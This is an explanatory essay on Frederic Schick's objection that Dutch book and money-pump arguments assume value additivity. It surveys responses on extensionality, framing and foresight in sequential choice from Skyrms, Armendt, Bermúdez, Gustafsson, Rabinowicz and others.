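# Schick's objection to Dutch book and money-pump arguments: additivity and extensionality

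## What does Schick say Dutch book arguments take for granted?

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability, and their best-known argument for this is about betting. If your credences break those laws, a bookmaker can put together a Dutch book against you, which is a set of bets that each seem acceptable to you at their price but together lose you money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti made it a foundation of his theory of probability in the 1930s.

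A money pump is like a Dutch book, but it applies to preferences rather than credences. It is a sequence of trades, each in line with your preferences, that leaves you paying for something you could have kept for free. In the standard case, given by Gustafsson (2022), you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. You start with A, swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to swap B for A.

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick published a short paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", arguing that neither Dutch book nor money-pump arguments prove what their users want. He objected to both on the grounds that an agent may be willing to make each of several deals on its own and still have no reason to make them all. Henry Kyburg had raised this point against Dutch books in 1978, as Armendt notes in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993).

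### A book against the addition rule

A bet here is a ticket that pays a fixed sum, the stake, if some proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The argument assumes that an agent values a ticket at her credence in the proposition times the stake, and will buy or sell it at that price. If her credence is 0.3, she values a $100 ticket at $30.

The laws of probability come down to three rules. No credence may be negative. A logical truth must have credence 1. And if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" must equal the sum of the credences in each.

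If an agent breaks either of the first two rules, a bookmaker can use a single ticket to guarantee that she loses money. Suppose her credence in "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" is 0.9. She values a $100 ticket on it at $90, so she will sell one at that price, and she is then certain to pay out $100. If her credence in some proposition is −0.1, she will pay someone $10 to take a $100 ticket on it, and she will owe that person another $100 if the proposition is true.

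The Dutch book for the addition rule uses three bets. Let h be the claim that one candidate wins an election and k the claim that a rival wins it. The agent has credence 0.3 in h, 0.3 in k and 0.5 in "h or k", but the rule requires 0.6 for "h or k". Each ticket pays $100 if its claim is true. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on h and a ticket on k for $30 each, and buys a ticket on "h or k" from her for $50. She has paid $60 and received $50.

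| Result | h ticket (bought) | k ticket (bought) | "h or k" ticket (sold) | Net paid in prices | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | +$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$10 | −$10 |
| k is true | $0 | +$100 | −$100 | −$10 | −$10 |
| neither is true | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$10 | −$10 |

The payoffs cancel in every row, so only the difference in prices remains. If her credence in "h or k" had been too high, say 0.7, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades, buying the two single tickets from her for $60 and selling her the third for $70. Her loss is always the stake times the amount by which her credences depart from the rule. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

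The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections to the step from this arithmetic to a verdict on the agent's rationality: the agent can decline to bet, she may never meet a cunning bookmaker, and a bookmaker who ran the same trades in reverse would hand her a sure gain. Schick's objection doesn't depend on any of these. He can grant that there is such a bookmaker and that the agent will happily buy or sell any one of the three tickets at the price her credence fixes.

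The agent's credences settle what she will pay for the h ticket alone, for the k ticket alone, and for the "h or k" ticket alone. To take $10 from her, the bookmaker also needs her to pay $60 for the h and k tickets together, and Schick does not grant that price. The argument gets the $60 by adding $30 to $30, so it assumes value additivity, meaning that several bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls this the package principle and lists Schick among those who object to it.

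### What a second ticket is worth

It is natural to think the bookmaker could avoid the issue by never offering a package. He sells the h ticket on Monday and the k ticket on Tuesday, and each time he asks only the price the agent has already named. Schick shows that this gains him nothing. He writes v(A/B) for the value that A has for someone who already holds B, and defines it as

v(A/B) = v(A and B) − v(B).

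This is the increment that A brings, or what the two are worth together less what the agent had already. Values are independent when v(A/B) = v(A), so that a bet is worth the same whatever other bets the agent holds. Substituting v(A) for v(A/B) in the definition and moving v(B) to the other side gives v(A) + v(B) = v(A and B), which is additivity. The steps also work in reverse, so independence and additivity are equivalent. A bookmaker who sells his tickets one at a time needs independence, so he also needs additivity.

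Suppose the bookmaker now offers the k ticket, also for $30, to the agent who bought the h ticket for $30. With both tickets, she would collect $100 if h or k is true and nothing otherwise, which is what a ticket on "h or k" pays. She values that ticket at $50, so adding the k ticket is worth $50 − $30 = $20 to her, and she will pay $20 for it and no more. If the bookmaker accepts $20 and then buys the "h or k" ticket from her for $50, she has paid $50, received $50, and lost nothing, though her credences are unchanged and still break the addition rule.

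Changing the order of the trades does not help him. Suppose he first buys the "h or k" ticket from her for $50, so that she owes $100 if either candidate wins. She puts the burden of that debt at $50. An h ticket would cover her if h is true and leave her exposed only to k, a burden she puts at $30, so she will pay $20 for it. She will then pay $30 for the k ticket, which clears the remaining debt, and her payments again total $50. This happens because an agent who prices every trade by its increment pays, in total, the difference in value between her final position and her starting one. Trades whose payoffs cancel leave her holding no tickets or debts, so they cost her nothing overall if she assigns that position zero value.

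Armendt restates the objection with the same increment, but thinks the story of successive offers is a little misleading. The addition rule governs credences held at a single moment, and everyone agrees that making one bet may change how a person feels about the next. But the objection does not depend on the sequence. If the agent is offered all three trades at once, she can see that the package costs $10 and pays nothing whatever happens. She turns it down, and can do so without revising the price of any single ticket.

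Ordinary cases suggest that an agent whose values behave like this need not be unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would gladly risk $2 for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper for the ride. Offered two such wagers, he would take either but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Hájek gives an example of the opposite kind, in which two prizes are together worth much more than the sum of their separate values, because neither alone is enough to pay for a bus ticket but the two together are.

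In Hájek's other example, a man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife, who hates his betting on politics, is in a good mood. Once he has bet on Labour, he should be less sure of her mood, so a bet on her mood is worth less to him than before, for reasons unrelated to what money can buy. Asking him to price the two bets separately would not reveal this change.

In all these cases the agent's credences may be faultless, so a defender of the Dutch book argument cannot treat a failure of additivity by itself as a sign of bad credences.

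### Two attempts to do with less

Schick considers whether the argument could work with the weaker assumption that, for each pair of propositions, there is at least one betting situation in which the values of the two bets are independent. The bookmaker could then wait for that situation and make his book there. This has some appeal, because the problem with bus fares arises only when $2 matters a great deal, as it does to a man with $4. It would disappear if he were richer or the sums were smaller. De Finetti recommended limiting the stakes for much the same reason, though Ramsey had already remarked that people are reluctant to bother with trifles.

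Schick does not think the weaker assumption rescues the argument, because it is still an assumption about the agent's values that she may fail to meet. The agent with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 does fail to meet it. For any stake S, she values each single ticket at 0.3S and the pair at 0.5S, because the pair pays what the "h or k" ticket pays. Once she has the first ticket, the second adds only 0.2S, so her values are not independent at any stake. If they had to be independent at some stake, the pair would have to be worth 0.6S to her there. Since the pair and the "h or k" ticket have the same payoffs, her credence in "h or k" would then have to be 0.6. Requiring this assumes the addition rule, which the Dutch book argument was supposed to establish.

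Hájek raises a different problem for restricting the argument to well-behaved cases. Suppose we count something as a Dutch book only when its bets do not interfere with one another. Then an agent who violates the laws of probability only for propositions where bets do interfere, like the man with his wife's mood, is not open to a Dutch book, and the theorem that every violator can be Dutch-booked is false. Yet such an agent's credences are supposed to be as irrational as any other violator's. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, responds by adding an explicit premise that if a person's credences should obey the laws of probability where bets do not interfere, then all of that person's credences should. He finds a precedent in Richard Jeffrey, who thought the same laws should hold for hypotheses about distant planets as for hypotheses about ball games. The premise is plausible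 and may well answer Hájek, but it does not help with an agent whose values are never independent at any stake.

The other repair appeals to values the agent might have had. Even if her actual values let her escape the bookmaker, he would have caught her if she had held the same credences but valued each bet independently of the others. Since she has the same credences in both cases, defenders of this repair conclude that the credences are at fault. Schick dismisses this move in a footnote, but philosophers continued to use it long afterwards. In 2004, David Christensen argued from what he called simple agents, who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He thought that if credences that violate the addition rule are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone.

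Schwarz's version is the most carefully laid out. Suppose agent X has credences that break the laws of probability, and agent Y has the same credences but very peculiar desires: whenever someone offers Y a bet, Y cares only about what that one bet will bring in. Y always chooses what looks best by this standard, and so accepts every bet in the Dutch book and suffers a sure loss that other choices would have avoided. Something has gone wrong with Y. Schwarz argues that the fault must lie in Y's credences, which X shares, because Y's desires are odd but not irrational and Y's way of deciding is faultless given those desires and credences.

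Schwarz concedes the weak point, which is that Y does not care about the total. The $10 loss appears only when someone adds up the three transactions, and Y never does. By Y's own standard, each transaction was fair and nothing has been lost. A Y who did care about the total would be a more convincing example, but it would have a reason to refuse the package, so we would again need to explain why it accepts. Schick's objection therefore applies to this imaginary agent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of Christensen: the Dutch book exposes a simple agent's combination of credences and preferences, and the argument does not rule out that the same credences might be harmless when combined with other preferences. Schick can accept that a bookmaker would ruin some agents with improper credences and independent values, because it does not follow that their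 credences caused the ruin.

### What the sure loss proves

Schick therefore concludes that if an agent's prices for the separate tickets do not add up, either her credences violate the laws of probability or her values are not independent, and the argument cannot show which. A second person might have proper credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 but refuse to put more than $50 into any one gamble. She too would pay $30, $30 and $50 for the three tickets taken singly, so a bookmaker who sees only these prices cannot tell her from the first agent.

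Schick's objection doesn't apply to a book that consists of a single bet, because there is no package to price. It therefore leaves alone the books against negative credences and against doubting a logical truth, though these still face the other objections. This doesn't help the Bayesian much, since the addition rule is central to the theory and the usual book against breaking it takes three bets. Books for other principles can need many more, and the book for the version of the addition rule that covers infinitely many propositions takes infinitely many. Hájek recalls a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but taking them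 all is a disaster, even though her preferences are not irrational.

Schick still calls improper credences incoherent, but he means something different by the word than de Finetti did. De Finetti called a set of credences incoherent if a bookmaker could make a book against it. For Schick, credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are incoherent because they break the principles of probability, whether or not anyone can exploit the person who holds them. He leaves open what makes a principle a test of coherence. This is a gap in his position, because the Dutch book argument at least gave a reason why credences should add up, and Schick rejects that reason without offering another.

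Schick's target throughout is additivity. The agent's escape depends on a different principle, extensionality, which says that a thing has the same value under every description. She never gives this principle up. She valued the pair of tickets at $50 because it has the same payoffs as the ticket on "h or k", which she also valued at $50. Schick never mentions extensionality in his paper. Skyrms brought the word into the dispute in *Coherence*, where he was replying to Kyburg and Schick.

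## Must the same bet have the same value however it is described?

To show that credences must add up, a defender of the Dutch book argument needs two equalities, which Armendt writes as a chain. Let V be the price at which the agent values a bet, and suppose that h and k cannot both be true. Then:

V(bet on h) + V(bet on k) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "h or k").

The left-hand equality is additivity. The right-hand equality is extensionality, because the two bets together have the same payoffs as a bet on "h or k" and so are the same thing under another description. If both equalities hold, an agent who prices tickets by her credences must obey the addition rule. Schick's agent values the two bets at $30 each separately, at $50 together, and at $50 as a bet on "h or k", so she violates only additivity.

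Ramsey had extensionality in mind, though he didn't use the word. He thought it absurd that "the precise form in which the options were offered" should determine what a person chooses, and wrote that this would happen to anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. He then added that a cunning bettor could exploit such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show. Skyrms reads the bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that the agent gives the same betting arrangement two different values. On this reading, coherence is what logicians call extensionality.

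This may seem a strange requirement for belief, because someone who does not know that the evening star is the morning star can believe something about one and not the other without making a logical error. Skyrms replies that the betting case involves no such ignorance of fact, since logic alone shows that the two descriptions describe the same arrangement.

If Ramsey and Skyrms are right, anyone whose credences break the addition rule has given the same thing two different values. Schick's agent looks like a counterexample, because she breaks the rule but values the pair of tickets the same as the "h or k" ticket. Skyrms therefore has to defend additivity as well, and most of his reply to Schick is about that.

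### Adding goods and adding utilities

Skyrms grants that the value of several goods together often differs from the sum of their separate values. A bet that pays a sow and a boar if a coin lands heads may be worth more to an agent than the sum of what she would value a bet that pays only the sow and a bet that pays only the boar. He thinks such cases involve a confusion between two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets pays all the goods that either bet pays. The mathematical aggregate pays, in every possible situation, something whose utility equals the sum of the utilities of the two payoffs. Utility here measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An outcome has utility 0.4 if she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst.

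Suppose a sow alone has utility 0.1, a boar alone 0.1, and a breeding pair 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the physical aggregate yields a utility of 0.5 and the mathematical aggregate yields 0.2. Skyrms claims additivity only for the mathematical aggregate. He compares the sow and boar to a quart of water and a quart of alcohol. Mixing them makes less than two quarts, but this does not refute arithmetic.

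He still has to prove that mathematical aggregates add, and he uses two principles. One is that a bet paying the same utility whatever happens is worth that utility. The other, substitution, is that replacing each of two bets with another that the agent values equally doesn't change the value of the aggregate. If tickets pay utility 1 and an agent values the h ticket and the k ticket at 0.3 each, she values each as highly as a sure payment of 0.3. By substitution, the two tickets together are worth as much as two sure payments of 0.3, which come to a sure 0.6. Since the two tickets together amount to a ticket on "h or k", by extensionality that ticket is also worth 0.6, and the addition rule follows.

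This deals with the farm animals and with the objection that an extra dollar means less to the rich. But Schick says in a footnote that his argument concerns utilities, not money, and his agent's case does not depend on what the prizes are. Because h and k cannot both be true, she never collects two prizes, so the physical and mathematical aggregates of her two tickets are the same. She values that aggregate at 0.5. Swapping each ticket for a sure 0.3 would turn something she values at 0.5 into something she values at 0.6. She therefore rejects the substitution principle, and Skyrms cannot use it against her without assuming what she denies.

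He writes that it is hard to see how anyone could attack the principle. In his set-up, payoffs combine only by addition, and holding one bet cannot change the probabilities that matter to another. These assumptions remove two common reasons for rejecting substitution, but there may be others.

For readers who still have doubts, Skyrms adapts an argument from Howard Raiffa that he thinks needs only the principle about sure payments. Suppose an agent cares about a proposition p only through her bets, and is indifferent between a bet on p and a bet against it. A gamble pays her utility 1 if a fair coin lands heads and p is true, or if it lands tails and p is false. She has an even chance of winning whether or not p is true, so the gamble is worth 1/2. The gamble can also be described as giving her a bet on p if the coin lands heads and a bet against p if it lands tails. She values these bets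 equally, so the gamble is worth the same as either one. Since it is the same gamble under both descriptions, each bet must be worth 1/2, and her credences in p and in its negation add up to 1.

An agent can resist this without giving the gamble two values. If she knows the odds on the coin but has no idea of the odds on p, she may value the gamble at 1/2 and each bet at only 0.3. She then has to reject the step from "however the coin lands, I will hold a bet worth 0.3" to "the gamble is worth 0.3". That step relies on substitution again, because it treats an uncertain bet inside a larger gamble as if it were a sure payment of the same value.

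### Is there a good reason not to add?

Armendt restates Ramsey's point without mentioning losses. He calls it "divided-mind inconsistency" when a person gives the same thing, at the same time, two different valuations that guide choice. He considers this a flaw in the person's judgments whether or not anyone exploits it, although a rich enough reward might make the flaw worth having. He admits that avoiding a divided mind guarantees only the right-hand equality in the chain. No principle of consistency requires values to add, so he asks what reasons a person could have for values that don't.

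His example is another man who needs bus fare. The man has $2 and the bus costs $1, but he would rather take a $6 cab. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows six, or make the same bet on a five, but he won't make both bets because if he lost both he would have to walk. Armendt points out that the dollar amounts leave out the value of the cab ride and the walk, so he supposes instead that the bets pay in amounts of value. If the man still refuses the pair, the natural explanation is that losing both bets is worse for him than the two separate losses added together.

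But a single bet at double the stake also compounds the loss. A man who thinks this way may accept $1 against $6 on a five and refuse $2 against $12, so his betting odds shift with the size of the bet. Bayesians assume that credences do not shift like this. How confident you are of a storm should not depend on whether you might lose your sailboat or only have to carry an umbrella. Armendt concludes that someone who rejects additivity for this reason should already have rejected the Bayesian idea of a credence, and has not found a fallacy in the Dutch book argument.

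That is a good reply to people who fear compounded losses, but Schick's agent doesn't fear them. She pays 0.3 of the stake for a ticket on h whether the stake is $100 or $200. Her values add when she holds two tickets on h and fail to add only when she holds one on h and one on k. Armendt can still ask her why, and he can't learn the reason from her three prices.

Armendt concedes that his reply covers only packages worth less than their parts. A package might also be worth more than its parts, for instance to someone who will pay extra for one broad insurance policy instead of two narrow ones. Fear of compounded losses does not explain that preference, and Armendt finds nothing in the Dutch book argument's existing assumptions that rules out such cases. He falls back on the view that the argument is an illustration, which keeps its value unless such cases turn out to be pervasive.

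Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, gives a principled account of such packages. He uses Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which allows a person with no evidence either way to have credence 0 in both a claim and its negation. He applies it to an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the rest are red or black in unknown proportion. On this theory a person may reasonably have credence 1/3 in yellow, 0 in red, 0 in black, and 2/3 in "red or black". By itself, a £1 ticket on red or on black is worth nothing to her. Once she holds the red ticket, the black one is worth about 67p to her. Economists call such goods complementary, like compact discs and a compact disc player.

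This person accepts extensionality, since she values the two tickets together at 67p and would also value a single ticket on "red or black" at 67p. Weatherson says an argument for the addition rule begs the question against her if it assumes her tickets are not complementary, and he credits this objection in outline to Schick. He doubts the Dempster–Shafer theory will work as a general theory of evidence, because it has trouble with updating. It also doesn't help Schick's own agent, whose two tickets are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, rather than more. But it provides the reason Armendt asked for, at least for packages of the kind he found hardest to exclude.

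In a further defence, Skyrms says that any serious critic of Dutch books must also question utility theory and its representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. Expected utilities add, so the axioms would settle the matter. Armendt admits that a determined critic can question the axioms too, because decision theorists chose some of them with the result in view. He quotes Richard Jeffrey, who said of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it".

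Weatherson takes up this challenge against Patrick Maher, who defends an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, if two gambles pay the same in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. The person with the urn violates it because she prefers £1 on yellow to £1 on red, but prefers £1 on "red or black" to £1 on "yellow or black", even though the second choice only adds £1 to both gambles if the ball is black. Maher redraws each choice as a tree, in which she decides in advance which colour to back if the ball is not black. He argues that since she faces the same decision in both trees, she should decide it the same way. Weatherson replies that a person who does not add values has good reason to deny that redrawing a table as a tree preserves the value of a choice.

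Maher regards the table and the tree as two representations of the same options. Whether he is right depends largely on what counts as the same option. If he is, someone who chooses differently in the table than in the tree violates extensionality as well as additivity, and the two assumptions are harder to separate than they appear in the chain.

### Valuing one thing in two ways

Mamou (2024), in *Framing it right?*, applies extensionality to choices as well as values, so redescribing an option should change neither how someone rates it nor what they choose. Schick came to question this principle. In *Understanding Action*, Schick (1991) argued that a theory of action should take account of how people understand their options, as well as what they believe and want. He used these "understandings" to explain inner conflict, weakness of will and several well-known puzzles about choice. In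 *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value*, Schick (1999) discussed people who value a situation by how much they would gain or lose compared with what they have now. Such a person would see a $50,000 salary as good after earning $40,000 but bad after earning $60,000. Some writers call this irrational, and Schick asked whether it is.

As Mamou describes the theory of understandings, a person may knowingly and rationally see one option in several ways and value it differently in each. Schick's 1986 objection does not depend on this thesis.

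José Luis Bermúdez defended a similar view in *Frame It Again* (2020). One of his main examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational, provided that the descriptions, which he calls frames, do not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. He holds that people's preferences are always for outcomes under a frame. His main reason is that some considerations lose their force when a person steps back from the frame in which they arise, so the person cannot always combine them into one overall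 preference.

Lau argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that Agamemnon's preferences are the everyday kind that hold only when all else is equal. You can prefer coffee to tea and still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Agamemnon can likewise prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still judge that he should kill her in this case. That judgment is about the act, however anyone describes it. Bermúdez would deny that Agamemnon can always reach such an overall judgment. Even so, Lau's reading shows that a person can have both preferences and accept extensionality.

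Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, finds a gap in Bermúdez's argument, since even reasons that move us only under a frame may go on to shape a preference about the act itself. Dohrn's main objection is that Bermúdez's reason for considering ordinary cyclic preferences irrational also applies to Agamemnon. Whatever an agent with cyclic preferences chooses, there is something she prefers to it, and Agamemnon knows that whichever option he takes, he prefers the other under some frame.

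Bermúdez could answer that Agamemnon acts under one frame at a time, and that under that frame he prefers no other option to the one he takes. Dohrn doubts that this helps. If the agent acts on whichever frame is most vivid, his choice is an accident, and if he can work out which frame he ought to act on, the conflicting preferences play no further role. Dohrn does allow that considering a hard choice under several frames can be a rational way to think it through.

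Mamou offers a different account of inner conflict, on which Agamemnon has a single act to evaluate but cannot weigh its consequences against each other. Agamemnon therefore has not settled on one value for the act, let alone given it two. This account seems closer to how people describe their own dilemmas, and it is consistent with extensionality.

Lau also suggests that we can accept rational framing effects without giving up extensionality by making the frame part of the option. If a student will succeed in a course only by thinking of intelligence as something that can grow, then taking the course with that attitude and taking it without are different options, and can have different values. But if every difference in how a person sees an option makes it a different option, extensionality rules nothing out. Mamou's thesis suggests counting only the differences that the agent cares about.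 On this view, framing is irrational when it leads someone to make inconsistent choices in situations that are equivalent by her own values.

### Selling high and buying back low

Since the Dutch book argument needs both equalities, an agent could block the proof by rejecting extensionality and keeping additivity. Suppose she values the h and k tickets at $30 each and the pair at $60, but values a ticket on "h or k" at $50. The equality between the pair and the "h or k" ticket then fails, so the proof no longer shows that her credence in "h or k" should be 0.6. The bookmaker can still sell her the pair for $60, buy the "h or k" ticket from her for $50, and leave her $10 poorer whatever happens. Schick's agent escaped those trades only because she valued the pair at $50.

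A trader can exploit this second agent with one ticket. Suppose she values it at $30 under one description and at $20 under another. He uses the first description to sell it to her for $30 and the second to buy it back for $20. She ends up with no ticket and $10 less than she had. Armendt thinks a bettor who makes a Dutch book against someone always does what this trader does, selling something at a high price and buying its equivalent back at a low one. Pricing each trade by what it adds to her holdings, as Schick's agent does, won't protect her, because under the second description she counts giving up the ticket as a loss of only $20.

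So rejecting extensionality does not by itself protect an agent from exploitation, and it may make her an easier target. Still, the trader succeeds only if she adopts each description as he offers it. If she remembers buying the ticket for $30 and keeps thinking of it in the same way, she will refuse to sell it for $20. She will also refuse if he proposes both trades together, because she can see that she would pay $10 for nothing. The sure loss shows that letting someone else choose her descriptions costs her money, but not which of her two prices is wrong or that having two is irrational.

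Armendt would say that her mind is divided, and that this is a fault whether or not a trader exploits it. Bermúdez does not think it is always a fault, because different frames can bring out different things that matter, such as a daughter's life and a duty to a goddess. But two descriptions of a ticket that pays $100 do not do this. If the agent knows that they describe the same ticket and cares only about what it pays, his theory gives her no reason to value it at $30 under one and $20 under the other.

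## Can an agent with cyclic preferences stop a money pump by looking back?

The trader with the $30 ticket profited by describing one thing in two ways. The standard money pump doesn't require redescription, because the agent really does prefer each thing the dealer offers to what she has.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first story of this kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and they owed it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr S can be a full professor on $5,000 (job A), an associate professor on $5,500 (job B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (job C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. He pays the department head $25 to move him from C to B and another $25 to move him from B to A. The department head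 then remembers that Mr S prefers C to A.

Their main complaint was that Mr S cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, rather than that he pays bribes. They thought a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) doubts that they even meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free, but later writers used the story for that purpose. If Mr S starts with A and pays $1 for each swap, first to C, then to B and then back to A, he has his old job and $3 less, and the department head can start again.

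Schick objects that the money-pump argument assumes values add over time. Mr S would pay $1 for any one of the swaps alone, so if their values add, all three are worth at least $3 to him. But together they return him to the job he started with, so as a set they are worth nothing to him. When the next offer comes, he can look back at the swaps he has already paid for and value the new one at zero.

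Schick's formula for increments suggests that Mr S might stop even sooner. He likes the first swap, from A to C, but not the first two together, which take him from A to B. So once he has made the first, the second has negative value for him. He stops at C, having paid $1 for a job he prefers to his old one. To do this he has to turn down B, although he prefers it to C.

### Seeing the trades in advance

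Schick also observed that Mr S could look ahead: "Seeing what is in store for him, he may well reject the offer". This became the better-known half of his objection. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty calls it the foresight response and quotes it together with Schick's remark that someone who sees what is happening can refuse further deals. But looking ahead is a different defence from refusing further deals after seeing what is happening. A person who looks ahead can act on his preferences at every step, as long as he predicts his later choices correctly.

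If the agent does not know which offers are coming, her loss may show only that the dealer knew more than she did. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a convincing pump has to work on someone who knows the dealer's whole plan. He tests the standard pump by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then using that prediction to settle the choice before it.

In the simple version of the pump, the only charge is a small fee for the last swap. A− is A minus that fee. The agent prefers A− to B, and she prefers C to A−. At the last step she would swap B for A−. At the second step, swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A−, so she would keep C. At the first step she expects to keep C if she takes it, and she prefers C to A, so she makes only that swap and pays nothing.

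Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that it does not stop. A persistent dealer makes three offers in all, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. She will accept at the last stage, because she prefers what he is offering and no further offers follow. Working backwards, she finds that refusing an earlier offer only leaves her one place further back in the cycle. If she refuses the first swap, she will end up with B, and if she accepts it, she will end up with A−. She prefers A−, so she makes all three swaps and pays.

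A standard objection to this reasoning concerns how the agent predicts what she would do after refusing the first offer. She assumes that she would choose rationally from then on. But if backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is itself irrational, and someone who had just acted irrationally might reasonably doubt that her next choices would be rational.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this difficulty by having the dealer ask for the money first. The agent has A. The dealer offers to leave for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers her B for A. If she refuses again, he offers her C for A. Accepting any offer ends the dealing, and she can keep A for free by refusing all three. The table works backwards from the last offer.

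| Step | Offer | What she gets if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C in exchange for A | A | Takes C |
| 2 | B in exchange for A | C, because of step 3 | Takes B |
| 1 | Keep A, pay the fee, end the offers | B, because of step 2 | Pays the fee |

At each step the recommended choice ends the sequence, so we need not assume anything about how she would behave after a mistake. If it were rational to refuse the fee, she would reach the second offer still trusting herself to choose rationally. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, she would expect to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and she would take B there. Since she prefers A− to B, refusing the fee is not rational either.

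The fee can be large. If a difference of one cent never reverses any of her preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until she pays more than a million dollars at the first step. Schick would not have thought the amount important, since he accepted that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

Oddly, the dealer in this pump gets his fee only from an agent who thinks ahead. An agent who considered each offer by itself would refuse to pay for what she had, refuse to give up A for B, and then swap A for C at no cost.

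Dougherty's money pump does not require the agent to predict her own choices. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. A seller offers her three swaps, each better for her whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and loses money. The pump works only if her choices do not influence one another and her preferences between flavours do not depend on how much of each she owns. The second condition is close to the value independence that Schick refused to grant.

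### Keeping A at the last step

Looking back at past losses can't help the agent against the pump in which the fee comes first. At the first step she has nothing to look back on, and at the third she has paid nothing and made no swaps. To end up with A for free, she has to keep it at the third step, although she prefers C. If she can count on herself to do that, the earlier choices are easy, because she will be choosing between B and A at the second step and between A− and A at the first. So the past fact that leads her to keep A at the third step has to be her earlier plan to keep it.

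Gustafsson excludes this by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the third step she can reach C and A. She would take C if there had been no earlier offers, and by separability those offers don't change which choice is rational.

The principle is less of a threat to Schick's reply to Dutch books. His agent offers only $20 for a second ticket because she still holds the first, which affects what she will collect. Separability permits her to consider the first ticket, since it is part of every outcome she can still reach. Mr S's earlier swaps, by contrast, have left him with only a job and less money. If he refuses B because he once held A, he is responding to something that doesn't affect the jobs and money he can now get.

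In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen rejected separability and defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent considers every outcome she could reach by planning, picks a plan with a good result, and carries it out. She would plan to keep A, refuse all three offers, and lose nothing. As Rabinowicz points out, she can do this only if she regards at least one of the outcomes as worth choosing from the whole set. An agent with cyclic preferences may not, and then she has no plan to carry out. Davidson and his colleagues saw this problem in Mr S.

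Gustafsson defends separability by arguing that if the resolute agent still prefers C, all things considered, when she reaches the third step, it is irrational for her to keep A. David Gauthier argued that sticking to a plan can make sense because it leaves the agent better off than she would have been without it. Our agent's plan gets her A without the payment that would have left her with A−. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan at the first step, when the alternative was A−, but that at the third step the alternative is C, which she prefers to A.

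Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that by the third step she prefers A. Rabinowicz read McClennen this way in 2000. Gustafsson answers that the argument was meant to show that something is wrong with cyclic preferences, so an agent who must give them up to avoid paying has conceded it. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to take C. Gustafsson finds it implausible that planning does this. He says that a real way of binding herself, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, would be an extra option at the first step. The dealer could then choose a case in which that option costs too much to be worth taking.

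Arif Ahmed proposed a different escape, which he called self-regulation. The agent avoids any choice that may lead to an option she would never pick from all those available at the start. She would never pick A−, because she prefers it only to B, and she prefers A to both. So she refuses to pay the fee, even if she expects to end up with B. Gustafsson objects that his own argument from the three steps still shows that this refusal is irrational. Ahmed answers that his agent does avoid exploitation, but Gustafsson considers that irrelevant to whether her preferences are rational.

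If an agent with cyclic preferences can keep her money by refusing to trade, her preferences alone do not guarantee that she loses it. The money-pump argument also needs the claim that refusing would be irrational, which someone who rejects separability has not granted.

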